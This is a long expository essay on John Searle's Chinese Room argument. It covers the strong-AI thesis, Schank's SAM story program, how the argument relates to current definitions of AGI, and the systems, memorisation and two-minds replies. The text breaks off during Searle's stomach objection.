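# The Chinese Room and the Difficulty of Artificial General Intelligence

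## What strong AI claims, and three ways it could be harder than expected

The Chinese Room is an argument in the philosophy of mind against the idea that running the right computer program is enough to give a machine a mind. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published it in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for handling Chinese characters so well that his answers pass for a native speaker's. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have disputed the argument ever since. Earlier critics had argued that researchers badly underestimated how hard it is to make a machine behave intelligently at all. A person can accept either criticism and reject the other, though people often confuse the two because both seem to count against "AI".

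### Strong and weak AI

Searle argued against a claim he called strong AI, which he distinguished from weak AI. According to weak AI, the computer is a tool for studying the mind. For example, a psychologist who writes a theory of memory as a program has to make the theory precise, and can then compare the program's results with what people do. Searle did not object to this. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program literally has a mind. On this view, the program makes the computer understand things in the same sense that people do, and therefore also explains how people understand them.

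Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer no, as a person would, because it had a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. A supporter of weak AI would treat this as a simulation from which psychologists might learn something. A supporter of strong AI would also claim that the machine understood the story and that its program explains how people understand such stories. Searle thought Schank's work supported neither of these further claims.

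The encyclopedia entry *Chinese room argument* (Van Gulick, 1998) defines strong AI as the view that instantiating (running) a program "is sufficient for having contentful mental states". Because the program alone must be sufficient, someone who thinks a machine would also need a body or the right chemistry does not hold strong AI in Searle's sense.

### The terms of the debate

A program is a set of rules for changing symbols based only on their form. Searle wrote in The New York Review of Books that an idealised computer takes steps such as printing a 0 on the tape, moving one square to the left, or erasing a 1. A physical system that carries out these steps implements the program, and it does not have to be electronic. Searle cited the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's design for a computer made of a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones.

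Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for combining and changing them. Semantics is what the symbols mean or refer to. If someone types "3 × 3 =" into a pocket calculator, it displays "9". The rules for which marks lead to which other marks are the calculator's syntax, while the fact that "9" stands for the number nine is part of the semantics. In Searle's view, that meaning comes entirely from the people who build and use the calculator.

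Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the property of being about something, which has no special connection with doing things on purpose. A belief about Paris has this property, and so does a desire for chocolate. Searle counted beliefs, desires and intentions as intentional states, but not anxiety that isn't about anything.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, not by the material that plays the role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* uses the example of a doorstop, which can be a brick, a wedge of wood or an old shoe, as long as it holds the door open. Functionalists similarly define pain as whatever state typically results from injury and leads to wincing and a wish for it to stop. Neurons play that role in people, but something else might play it in a Martian.

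Computationalism is the form of functionalism in which the relevant roles are computational. A computationalist about memory, for instance, would say that remembering a name is storing and retrieving information through certain steps, and that any system that goes through the same steps also remembers the name. This connects functionalism to strong AI, because if having a mind is just carrying out certain computations, then anything that carries them out has a mind, even a computer made of stones and toilet paper.

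The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and, on Turing's proposal, should count it as intelligent if he mistakes it for a person. The test depends only on the machine's output, so the man in Searle's room would pass it, and Searle therefore took it as a rival to his own position.

### Whether anyone held it

"Strong AI" is Searle's own label, so it is fair to ask whether anyone held the view he was attacking. The evidence on Schank is mixed. Searle added a note that he was not attributing the two claims to Schank, but the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes a 1978 paper in which Schank wrote that his program "understands stories about domains about which it has knowledge". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research at Carnegie-Mellon University, are clearer examples. As early as 1957, they said in a lecture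 that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", as partly reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020).

Newell and Simon set out their considered position in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in 1976 as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. The lecture defines a physical symbol system as one that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into larger structures called expressions. The system also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. The definition further requires designation and interpretation. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out.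 Newell and Simon pointed out that general-purpose computers come close to fitting this description.

They then proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, which is that such systems have "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" meant that any system showing general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" meant that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. "General intelligent action" meant the scope of intelligence seen in human action, where behaviour suits the system's ends and adapts to the demands of the environment, within some limits of speed and complexity. They presented this as an empirical hypothesis that evidence could overturn, like the germ theory of disease.

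This wording bears on Searle's argument in two ways. Newell and Simon thought their machines' symbols referred to something. They described formal logic as a game with meaningless tokens, but credited list processing, a programming technique of 1956, with giving machines symbols that designate. By their own account, though, those symbols largely designated other symbol structures inside the same machine, so a critic could still ask how any of them came to stand for a hamburger. The hypothesis is also about action, so someone could accept it and still doubt that a machine that acts intelligently has any inner life.

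In a 1980 paper, Newell proposed that the symbols in physical symbol systems are the same symbols that humans use every day. He wrote that humans are physical symbol systems, and that by virtue of this "mind enters into the physical universe". Port, who collects passages from the paper in a student handout, *'Physical Symbol Systems' and Human Cognition*, remarks that Newell "almost defines" strong AI in them. Searle also had earlier papers to cite, including one from 1963 in which, by Searle's account, Newell and Simon claimed that computers have exactly the kind of cognition that humans have.

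They were not alone. The philosopher John Haugeland traced the computational view of thought back to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that reasoning is "but reckoning". Haugeland judged that within three decades of the electronic computer's arrival, this view had become the most important theoretical hypothesis in psychology. Searle reviewed a collection by Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett in The New York Review of Books and quoted one of them as writing, "Minds exist in brains and may come to exist in programmed machines." He admitted that people seldom stated the whole doctrine outright. People did hold the position, then, but its best-known formulation is more cautious than the one he attacked.

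### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that performs about as well as people across most intellectual tasks, though researchers disagree about the details. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper divides cognition into ten broad abilities, following a standard model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results, and gives each ability a tenth of the total score. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. (A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, usually then trained further to answer and act.) Newer models have overtaken both, but the scoring method is still useful here because every point comes from a task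 that a system either does or fails to do, such as recalling a story after a delay or inferring an unstated rule from feedback.

OpenAI has used a different definition, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025): "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine could easily meet one definition but not the other. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out specialised economic know-how, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that their definition also excludes autonomous agency, which OpenAI's requires. Other researchers object to using humans as the standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

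None of these definitions mentions understanding in Searle's sense, or consciousness. In one case the omission was deliberate. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the Google DeepMind researchers who proposed a scale of "Levels of AGI" chose to define AGI by "capabilities rather than processes" because so little is known about the mechanisms inside many AI systems.

AGI is therefore a claim about performance and strong AI is a claim about minds, although some writers use the terms almost interchangeably. Either claim can be true of a system without the other.

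AGI is defined by performance, so a machine that equalled people at every intellectual task would qualify, but whether it had a mind would remain an open question. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991) that no Turing test can guarantee a mind, and that a machine's successful performance can be explained without assuming that it has one. Searle made the same point about his desk adding machine, which he said could calculate but had no intentionality. A functionalist may answer that a machine with the full range of human abilities and the right internal organisation would also have a mind. That may be correct, but it needs its own argument, because it does not follow from the definition of AGI.

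A creature can have a mind without general intelligence. Searle thought it natural to credit dogs and apes with mental states, and no dog would do well on Hendrycks's tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the possibility of a robot with the consciousness, desires and beliefs of a dog but no grasp of language. If the robot had these states because of its program, strong AI would be true, but AGI might still be a long way off. The AI pioneer John McCarthy wrote that even thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". Searle insisted on taking this remark literally, which would mean that most houses contain a machine with a mind. He thought this fatal to strong AI as a science of the mind, because such a science ought to be able to tell minds from thermostats.

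Searle allowed that a manufactured brain could think if its artificial neurons were enough like ours. Such a brain might be AGI and have a mind, but strong AI could still be false if the mind came from the brain's physical make-up and not from a program.

### Three ways to underestimate the difficulty

A critic who complains that AI's founders underestimated the difficulty may have any of three things in mind, and different evidence bears on each.

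The objection may be constitutive, meaning that it concerns what it is to have a mind. On this reading, running a program could never amount to having a mind, so "difficulty" is a slightly misleading word, because faster hardware and cleverer programmers would bring the goal no nearer. Searle's argument is constitutive because he grants that the machine answers perfectly but denies that it understands any of its answers. How well a machine performs therefore neither supports nor refutes his argument. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose also makes a constitutive claim, that computation cannot account for consciousness. But he bases it partly on Kurt Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems, so he is also making a capability claim about what machines can do in mathematics.

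A capability claim is a claim that competent behaviour takes far more than researchers supposed. Schank's program could answer a few questions about what happened in a restaurant by using a stored description of how restaurants work. An open conversation might turn to the speaker's height, breakfast or opinion of Mao, and a program would need much more knowledge, or much more of something else, to cope with all of these. Machines can refute such a claim by doing the tasks, or support it by continuing to fail for decades after their designers expected them to succeed.

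The third complaint is that the method in use cannot reach the goal, though another might. Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, argued from 1965 onwards that formal rules for manipulating symbols could not capture key features of human mental life. This criticism of method also implied a capability claim, since programs built from such rules would fall short in what they did. Critics of language models, such as the psychologist Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, argue that networks trained to predict text will not reach general intelligence without some further ingredient, which is a method claim about a newer technique.

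It is hard to tell a capability problem from a method problem while a research programme is under way, because a stalled project looks the same in both cases. Newell and Simon gave a more comfortable explanation for slow progress in their lecture. They conceded that chess programs had improved slowly, but said that the total effort spent on them had been small and that modest resources had mainly set the pace of AI in general. If limits to their hypothesis existed, they wrote, these "have not yet become apparent". More money and time could test their explanation of slow progress, as could a rival method that succeeded where rules had failed, but neither would settle whether the resulting machine understood anything.

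## Searle's Chinese Room argument

### The story program

Searle aimed his argument at SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), a program Schank's group wrote at Yale in the 1970s. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, Schank and Abelson (1975) described SAM as "capable of using scripts to understand". A script lists the events people expect in a familiar situation, in their usual order. *Understanding Connected Text*, a set of university course slides on the Yale programs, gives a simple restaurant script: go to a restaurant, be seated, read the menu, order food, eat it, pay, and leave.

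A program needs background knowledge to understand stories because storytellers leave out most of the events. In one example from the slides, John is hungry, goes into Goldstein's, orders a pastrami sandwich, gets it quickly and leaves the waitress a large tip. Readers know that Goldstein's is a restaurant and that John ate the sandwich, though the story mentions neither.

SAM processed a story one sentence at a time. A parser turned each sentence into a structured description of an event, so that differently worded sentences with the same meaning produced the same description. SAM compared this description with key patterns in its scripts to identify the story's script. It then predicted likely next events and fitted each new sentence into the script, with John as the customer and the sandwich as the food. This produced a chain of linked events, including those the story left out, which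 SAM used to answer questions.

In the version of the burnt hamburger story that SAM processed, John orders a hot dog, but the waiter says they don't have any. He asks for a hamburger instead, it comes burnt, and he leaves. When asked why John didn't eat the hamburger, SAM answered, "Because the hamburger was overdone." It also answered that John hadn't paid because he was angry about the hamburger and left. The story doesn't mention eating, paying or anger. SAM could supply all three because its scripts had different paths for normal visits and visits that ended early, and leaving after getting a burnt hamburger matched a path in which the customer neither eats nor pays. Searle paired his own version of the story with a second one, in which the customer is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip. In that case, the script leads to the answer that he ate it.

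Searle picked Schank's program because he knew it better than its rivals, but he said his argument didn't depend on its details. He thought the argument applied equally to Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA, to Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which carried out typed orders about toy blocks, and to any other computer simulation of human thought. His argument also didn't rely on the programs' mistakes, such as when FRUMP, a related program, processed the headline "Pope's death shakes the western hemisphere" and reported an earthquake. Searle assumed that the programmers would fix all such mistakes, and asked whether the program would then understand anything.

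### Inside the room

Searle suggested testing a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if our own minds worked as the theory says all minds do. He therefore imagined himself in the computer's place, sitting in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and isn't even confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him three batches of Chinese symbols, along with rules in English, which he understands. Nobody tells him that each item corresponds to a part of Schank's program.

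| What Searle has in the room | What the people outside call it | What it corresponds to in SAM |
|---|---|---|
| The first batch of Chinese symbols | "A script" | Stored knowledge about restaurants |
| The second batch | "A story" | The text about the hamburger |
| The third batch | "Questions" | "Did the man eat the hamburger?" |
| The rules in English | "The program" | The instructions for matching stories to scripts and producing replies |
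| The symbols he hands back | "Answers to the questions" | The printed reply |
| Searle himself | | The computer that runs the program |

Searle uses one set of rules to match the second batch with the first. He uses another set, which comes with the third batch, to match its symbols with the earlier ones and to choose which symbols to hand back. All the rules identify symbols by their shapes alone. In a later version of the story, Searle gave the example of a rule to take a "squiggle-squiggle" sign from one basket and put it next to a "squoggle-squoggle" sign from another. When the question about the hamburger comes in, Searle looks up its shapes, compares them with the shapes in the story and the script, and hands back the shape that the rules specify, which means "no". His answer is correct, but he doesn't know that anyone asked him a question or that it was about food.

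After some practice, Searle's answers in Chinese are as good as a native speaker's. He also makes a comparison with English that people often leave out when they retell the story. The people outside give him stories and questions in English too, which he answers as a native speaker. Someone who reads only the answers will find the two sets equally good, but Searle understands the English sentences and has no idea what the Chinese ones mean. Because the same man in the same room produces both sets, his intelligence and his brain can't account for the difference in understanding.

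Searle rejected one of the two claims he attributed to strong AI more firmly than the other. He flatly denied that the machine understands the story. In the room, he has everything a program could give him and understands nothing, so Schank's computer, which has no more than he has, understands nothing either. He was more careful about the claim that the program explains how people understand stories. The room shows that running the program isn't enough for understanding, but running some program might still be part of what people do when they understand English. Searle admitted that he hadn't shown this to be false, but he called it incredible and said that nobody had given the slightest reason to believe it.

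### Forerunners

Several people had imagined something similar before Searle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) asked readers to picture a machine that could think and feel, enlarged until they could walk into it as they would a mill. They would see only parts pushing on other parts, and nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that no machine can have perceptions. Searle couldn't accept this, because he thought the brain is a machine that thinks. Yet a visitor who walked through an enlarged brain would also see nothing that looked like a thought. Anyone who relies on the feeling that a mere mechanism couldn't understand Chinese therefore has to explain why the same feeling is wrong about neurons.

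In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a program written as instructions that a person follows step by step, and said he had written one that played chess. The person needn't know the rules of chess, or even that the symbols are chess moves. Turing had seen something similar during the war, when human "computers" followed his written procedures for deciphering German messages without having to know what the procedures were for.

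The Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich, under the name A. Dneprov, extended the idea to language in his 1961 story "The Game". In a stadium, 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The main character concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking. Each student carries out only a tiny part of the program, so nobody would expect any one of them to understand the sentence. Searle's room instead has a single operator who carries out every step, can say whether he understands the Chinese, and can compare it with his understanding of English.

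### The argument as a refutation of strong AI

The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out the narrow form of the argument, which concerns only the room, in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, then there is a program for Chinese, C, such that any computing system that runs C thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run C without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

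This is a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that refutes a claim by showing that it leads to something false. The word "any" in step 1 makes strong AI easy to refute, because one system that runs the program without understanding is enough. Strong AI has the form ∃C ∀x (x runs C → x understands), meaning that some program gives understanding to everything that runs it. Searle's reply has the form ∀C ∃x (x runs C ∧ x does not understand), meaning that whatever the program is, something could run it without understanding. Each statement is the negation of the other, so if Searle's reply is true, strong AI is false. The reply has to cover every program, which is why Searle insisted that the room could contain any program the reader likes. If he had considered only SAM, a supporter of strong AI could have said that SAM was the wrong program.

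The word "thereby" also matters, because strong AI requires that running the program produces the understanding. An operator who already knew Chinese would understand the questions, but not because he followed the rule book.

Step 1 is mostly a matter of what Searle meant by strong AI, but it leaves unclear who or what is supposed to understand. Schank was inconsistent about this, crediting the computer with understanding in the title of his 1978 paper and the program in the text. If a supporter of strong AI thinks the understanding belongs to something other than the part that carries out the instructions, then whether the man in the room understands is the wrong question. This is the basis of the systems reply, which holds that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system, including the rules and the notes, does. Its supporters accept Searle's report about himself but deny that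 it shows there is no understanding in the room.

Step 2 rests on the thought experiment, particularly Searle's statement that it is "quite obvious" that he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Some critics dispute even this. The philosopher Larry Hauser accused him of moving from "it seems to me that I understand nothing" to "I understand nothing", which is a mistake if someone can understand a language without being aware of it. That is possible in principle, but the man in the room can't say what the Chinese word for hamburger refers to, use it to order lunch, or translate it into English. His unconscious understanding would seem to consist only of producing the right symbols, and whether that is enough is the point in dispute.

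Other critics have doubted whether Searle could run the program. The philosopher Mark Sprevak objected to the assumption that any system can run any program. In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the argument because a program that could pass the Turing test in Chinese was so far beyond existing technology that it amounted to science fiction. His objection is less convincing now that language models hold fluent conversations. Searle also assumed such a program only for the sake of argument, granting his opponents the machine they hoped to build.

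Supporters of the robot reply and the brain simulator reply agree with Searle that running a program like Schank's in a closed room produces no understanding. But they think a computer with cameras and arms, or one that simulated a Chinese speaker's brain cell by cell, might understand. They therefore dispute how far his result extends beyond the case he described.

### The argument from syntax and semantics

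Searle later presented a more general argument that doesn't mention a room. He gave it in *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore no program by itself is sufficient for a mind.

Searle thought that nearly everyone in the debate already accepted the premises. He took it to be true by definition that programs are formal. Critics such as Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers object to how Searle used this definition, not to the definition itself. They argue that a program does nothing until it is run, whereas a running computer is a physical system with its own causes and effects, so a fact about the written program may not hold for the running machine.

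Searle thought it obvious that minds have contents, since beliefs and desires are about things. Hardly anyone would deny this outright, but Dennett denies that the contents exist independently of anyone's interpretation. He argues that we attribute beliefs to people because this helps us predict what they will do, and that we can attribute beliefs to a machine for the same reason. If he is right, Searle's premise is true only in a sense that may also apply to computers.

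Searle's argument depends mostly on the premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics. Formal logic gives the premise some support. A logician who designs a formal language first lists the symbols and the rules for combining them, and has to say separately what the symbols mean, because the rules don't determine it. Searle also supported the premise with the room, where the man has all the syntax that a program could supply and still has no semantics. The philosopher William Rapaport rejects the premise and argues that understanding is a special kind of syntactic structure, in which words connect to concepts that are also made of symbols. Supporters of the robot reply can accept the premise and add that a symbol's links to the outside world give it a meaning.

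It isn't clear how the premise and the thought experiment are related. Searle called the premise a conceptual truth, and said that the room only reminds us of something "we knew all along". If so, the room only illustrates the premise, and finding a flaw in the room doesn't weaken the premise. But computationalists think that having a mind with contents just is having the right computational organisation, so they don't regard the premise as a conceptual truth. To them, Searle has simply denied the theory he set out to refute. The philosopher Tim Crane made this complaint, although he thought Searle's assumption was correct.

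Alternatively, the room may be evidence for the premise. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who criticised Searle in *Scientific American* in 1990, took it this way. The premise is then only as secure as the judgement that nothing in the room understands Chinese. The 1984 argument looks more rigorous than the story, but it independently supports Searle's conclusion only if he can defend the premise without the room.

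Hauser, who also wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the argument, regrets that most people have continued to discuss the story instead of the premises. He thinks people's intuitions about the story can't be reconciled. He seems right about this, but turning to the premises doesn't avoid the conflict, because someone who thinks the room as a whole understands Chinese will probably also think the right syntax can produce semantics.

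### What Searle did not claim

Searle said that machines can obviously think, because human beings are biological machines. He accepted that a manufactured brain could think too, if it was enough like ours. Many people wrongly believe that he tried to prove machines can't think.

Searle even accepted that a digital computer can think, though for a trivial reason. He believed that we can describe anything as running some program. The pen on his desk, for instance, runs a program with the single instruction "Stay there." In this sense, brains are digital computers, and brains think. Searle denied only that something could think solely because it runs the right program.

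To explain what else a machine would need to have a mind, Searle added the premise that brains cause minds. It follows that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's in this respect. In his comparison, if a petrol engine drives a car at seventy-five miles an hour, a diesel engine that does the same must have at least as much power, but it needn't work in the same way. Martians might have only green slime in their heads, but if the slime produced conscious thought, it would have the necessary powers. Searle considered which materials can do this an empirical question, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But because he held that no program is enough for a mind, he concluded that the brain can't produce one solely by running a program.

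Some of Searle's critics have overstated what his argument shows, and Hauser argues that Searle did too. According to Hauser, Searle used "strong AI" both for the claim that computers really think and for the claim that thinking is nothing more than computation. If the Chinese Room argument works, it refutes the second claim. It doesn't follow that computers can't think, because a computer might have whatever else thinking requires.

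This is a good objection to Searle's claim that Schank's computer understands nothing. To infer that from the thought experiment, Searle also needed the premise that the computer has nothing relevant that the man lacks. He asserted this, and he thought stones, water pipes and toilet paper were obviously the wrong sort of stuff to have a mind. But he also held that which materials can produce a mind is an empirical question, so he couldn't settle it for silicon by imagining himself in a room.

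Some researchers at Berkeley offered what Searle called the many mansions reply. They said his argument assumed AI would always be limited to the computers of the time. Even if he is right that understanding depends on certain causal processes in the brain, they argued, engineers will eventually build devices with those processes, and the result will be artificial intelligence.

Searle had no real objection to the idea that some machine will think one day, except that it makes strong AI trivial by redefining it as whatever artificially produces and explains cognition. The original claim, that mental processes are computational processes over formally defined elements, had interested him because it was precise. Someone who gives up that claim is no longer defending the view Searle attacked, and leaves him no definite hypothesis to test.

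His answer is fair, but it shows how little his argument rules out. An engineer who wants to build a thinking machine, and doesn't care whether the program alone produces the thinking, can accept the whole argument. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, agreed that existing computers didn't understand language, but expected future machines to do so by "chaotic emergent methods that are massively parallel". If those methods are still programs, Searle's argument applies to them as much as to SAM. If they depend on physical properties that a program doesn't specify, Searle's only disagreement with Kurzweil was over whether those properties would produce understanding.

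### What "understand" means

Searle's critics often told him that understanding comes in degrees and in different kinds, and that in some cases we have to decide whether to use the word because no fact settles the matter. Searle agreed but thought this irrelevant, because he needed only clear cases. He understood stories very well in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. His car and his adding machine understood nothing either. He held that a computer running Schank's program, like the adding machine, had "zero" understanding, rather than the partial understanding he had of German.

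People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, or that an adding machine "knows how" to add but not to divide. Searle thought it natural to talk this way about tools, since we build them for our own purposes and extend our own intentionality to them. He wrote that the question of whether computers understand wouldn't be worth discussing if Schank's computer understood stories only in the way a door understands instructions. He discussed it because Newell and Simon had claimed that computers have the same kind of cognition as people.

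Schank's own claim was harder to classify. In 1978 he gave a technical definition under which SAM understands a story if it can "create a linked causal chain of conceptualizations that represent what took place". SAM's answers about the hamburger show that it did produce such chains. If this is all that "understand" means, SAM understood stories, and the Chinese Room is no objection. But to conclude that SAM understood stories in the way that people do, one would have to show that human understanding also consists of building such chains.

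The word "represent" in the definition raises the same problem. Schank's programmers knew that one symbol in the chain stood for a hamburger and another for leaving a restaurant, but Searle would say that the symbols meant nothing to the machine. Schank seems to have moved closer to this view. In 2015 he wrote that no computer can "understand when you tell it something", and that IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, "doesn't know what it is saying".

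Other critics think the ordinary meaning of "understand" shouldn't decide the matter. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that Searle was only exploring facts about the English word, which people are reluctant to use outside certain typical conditions, and that nothing of scientific importance depended on it. Ned Block, a philosopher who commented on Searle's paper when it first appeared, suggested that we might have to change our concept of understanding if some computers turned out to belong to the same natural kind as people. Scientists do revise everyday concepts this way. But Block's suggestion depends on finding that the machines and people share the properties that matter, and Searle meant the room to show that running a program doesn't guarantee this.

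Simon, who had helped to provoke the argument, returned to it with Eisenstadt in the 2002 paper "A Chinese Room that Understands", where they divided strong AI into two theses. "Logical strong AI" is the thesis that a program that passes the Turing test necessarily understands, and they agreed that Searle had refuted it. "Empirical strong AI" is the thesis that someone can program a computer that convincingly meets our ordinary criteria for understanding, and they thought his argument didn't refute it. They insisted that nobody could settle the question without a definition of "understand" that provided a test. Following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, they pointed out that we are never completely certain that another person understands us either.

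It is reasonable to ask for a way to test a scientific claim, and Searle didn't offer one. He relied on the man in the room knowing that Chinese means nothing to him, and nobody can check for the equivalent in a computer. He also stipulated that the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so no test of the answers could reveal the difference. Searle didn't see this as a weakness, because he was asking what understanding is, not how to detect it. In the other minds reply, his critics argued that behaviour is also our only evidence that other people understand.

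Simon and Eisenstadt's test for understanding was whether a system uses intensions, which are roughly the criteria that determine which things a word applies to. They examined three existing programs and found that they learned these criteria by associating words with the things they stand for, "as detected through sensory stimuli". They judged the evidence for empirical strong AI to be overwhelming, and thought understanding was easier to establish in a machine than in a person because we can see exactly how the machine works. But a system that learns what "hamburger" means from sensory stimuli has a connection to hamburgers as well as a program, so even if it understands the word, that is no evidence that the program alone would have been enough.

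## Whether something other than the man understands Chinese

The man in the room can say with some authority that he doesn't understand Chinese. Searle inferred from this that nothing else in the room understands it either. The most common reply accepts the man's report but rejects Searle's inference.

### The systems reply

According to the systems reply, the man is one component of a larger system, which also includes the ledger of rules, the scratch paper for his calculations and the stored Chinese symbols. The philosopher Georges Rey compared him to a computer's central processing unit, the part that carries out instructions. A computer can play chess although its processor doesn't understand the game, and likewise the system might understand Chinese although the man doesn't. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, argued that people understand English and their brains only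 make this possible, so Searle was wrong to look for understanding in a component that does a brain's job.

A critic who claims that the system does understand Chinese has to give a reason for believing it. The quality of the answers can't be the reason, because Searle assumed from the start that the answers were good and denied that this was enough. He therefore said that the reply begs the question, meaning that it assumes what it ought to prove. A critic who claims only that the system might understand Chinese, for all the man can tell us, has much less to prove. Searle said he had refuted strong AI, so he has to rule that possibility out.

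In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland agrees that the systems reply begs the question, and he doesn't believe that Schank's program understood its stories. But he considers Searle's argument invalid, because its premise is about the man and its conclusion is about the system. By the same reasoning, if a company's cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, then neither has the company.

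Searle later aimed a version of the argument at neural networks, which consist of simple connected units that switch each other on and off. He imagined a gym full of men who speak only English, each doing the work of a unit or a connection. Copeland suggests that they might pass each other green tokens to excite a neighbour and red ones to inhibit him, following lists of how many tokens to give to whom. None of the men would learn any Chinese, but Copeland thinks it is even more obviously a mistake here to conclude that the whole arrangement couldn't learn it.

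He also objects to Searle's next inference, from the gym to the network it simulates. Searle often said that a simulation lacks the powers of the real thing, since a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. If so, the gym might not understand Chinese even if the network it simulates does.

Some inferences from parts to wholes are sound. If every part of a statue is bronze, the statue is bronze. Searle needs a reason to think that a system's understanding depends on its operator's in a similar way. He first responded that he found it hard to see how anyone "not in the grip of an ideology" could believe that a man who doesn't understand Chinese might, combined with bits of paper, form something that does. He also gave an argument in which the man works without the paper.

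### Memorising the rules

Searle supposed that the man memorises the rules and all the Chinese symbols, and does the calculations in his head. The man can then work outdoors. Every part of the system is now inside him, yet he still doesn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. Searle concluded that the system doesn't know either, because it is just a part of him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Searle's argument with a later one by Andy Clark and David Chalmers about Otto, a man who has lost much of his memory and writes in notebooks what he would otherwise remember. If Otto can keep an ability by moving information out of his head, Searle should be able to gain whatever abilities the room had by moving its information into his own head. But he gains no understanding of Chinese, which suggests to him that the room never had any.

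Copeland accepts that this version of the argument is valid, provided that it includes two premises:

1. The system is part of the man.
2. If the man can't understand Chinese, no part of him can.

The second premise applies the general principle that if someone can't do something, no part of him can. Searle gave no argument for this principle, and Copeland offers a counterexample in which AI researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex, without harming his other faculties. The program proves theorems in tense logic, which deals with statements about the past and the future. The researchers type in formulas, and the man sees the results on a screen but doesn't understand them. Part of him can therefore prove theorems that he can't.

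If Searle insists that the victim can now prove theorems even though he denies it, then a person's sincere denial doesn't settle what he can do. Yet Searle relies on such a denial from the man who memorised the rules. Searle also can't easily reply that only whole people understand things, because, as Copeland points out, he saw nothing odd in saying that his brain understands English in an exchange with Dennett.

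One difference between the two cases might help Searle. Copeland's victim takes no part in proving the theorems, whereas the man who has memorised the rules deliberately carries out every step. Perhaps someone who consciously does all the work must be aware of any understanding it produces. Turing's paper machine makes this doubtful. A person who had memorised Turing's chess program could call out good moves without knowing that he was playing a game, because he could know each step without knowing what the steps accomplish together. Searle could answer that playing chess only requires making the right moves, while understanding Chinese requires more than giving the right answers. He may be correct, but he began with that view of understanding, and having the man memorise the rules adds no support for it.

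The burden of proof is therefore still on Searle. He needs the general principle, or a narrower one that leads to the same conclusion, and his critics only have to show that he hasn't justified it.

### Two minds in one head

Searle anticipated the suggestion that the man who has memorised the rules contains two subsystems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. He replied that the two aren't remotely alike. The English subsystem knows what a hamburger is and can tell that the stories are set in restaurants. On his account, the Chinese subsystem knows only which squiggle comes after which. He added that it is merely a part of the English subsystem, which is following rules written in English.

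David Cole proposed in 1984 that the man would resemble a case of multiple personality. One person in his head would speak only English and another only Chinese. If the English speaker said that the Chinese symbols meant nothing to him, that would be no better evidence about the Chinese speaker than one stranger's ignorance is about another's. Block defended a similar view in 1998.

Searle's description of the Chinese subsystem has a weakness. It is the man who knows, when he follows the rules, that one squiggle comes after another. If the subsystem were a separate mind, it might know other things, and it would give a sensible answer to anyone who asked it in Chinese what a hamburger is. Searle would say that the answer is just more symbols. He is entitled to say so, but he can't then cite the subsystem's ignorance as evidence against his critics, because they don't agree that it is ignorant.

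Searle's second objection was that the critics' standard would give minds to almost anything. At some level of description, his stomach processes information and runs any number of programs, so if input, output and a program are enough for understanding, his stomach understands something. He thought it wouldn't help to say that the Chinese system handles information while the stomach handles food, because the Chinese is meaningless squiggles to the man, and an outside observer could treat food as information too.

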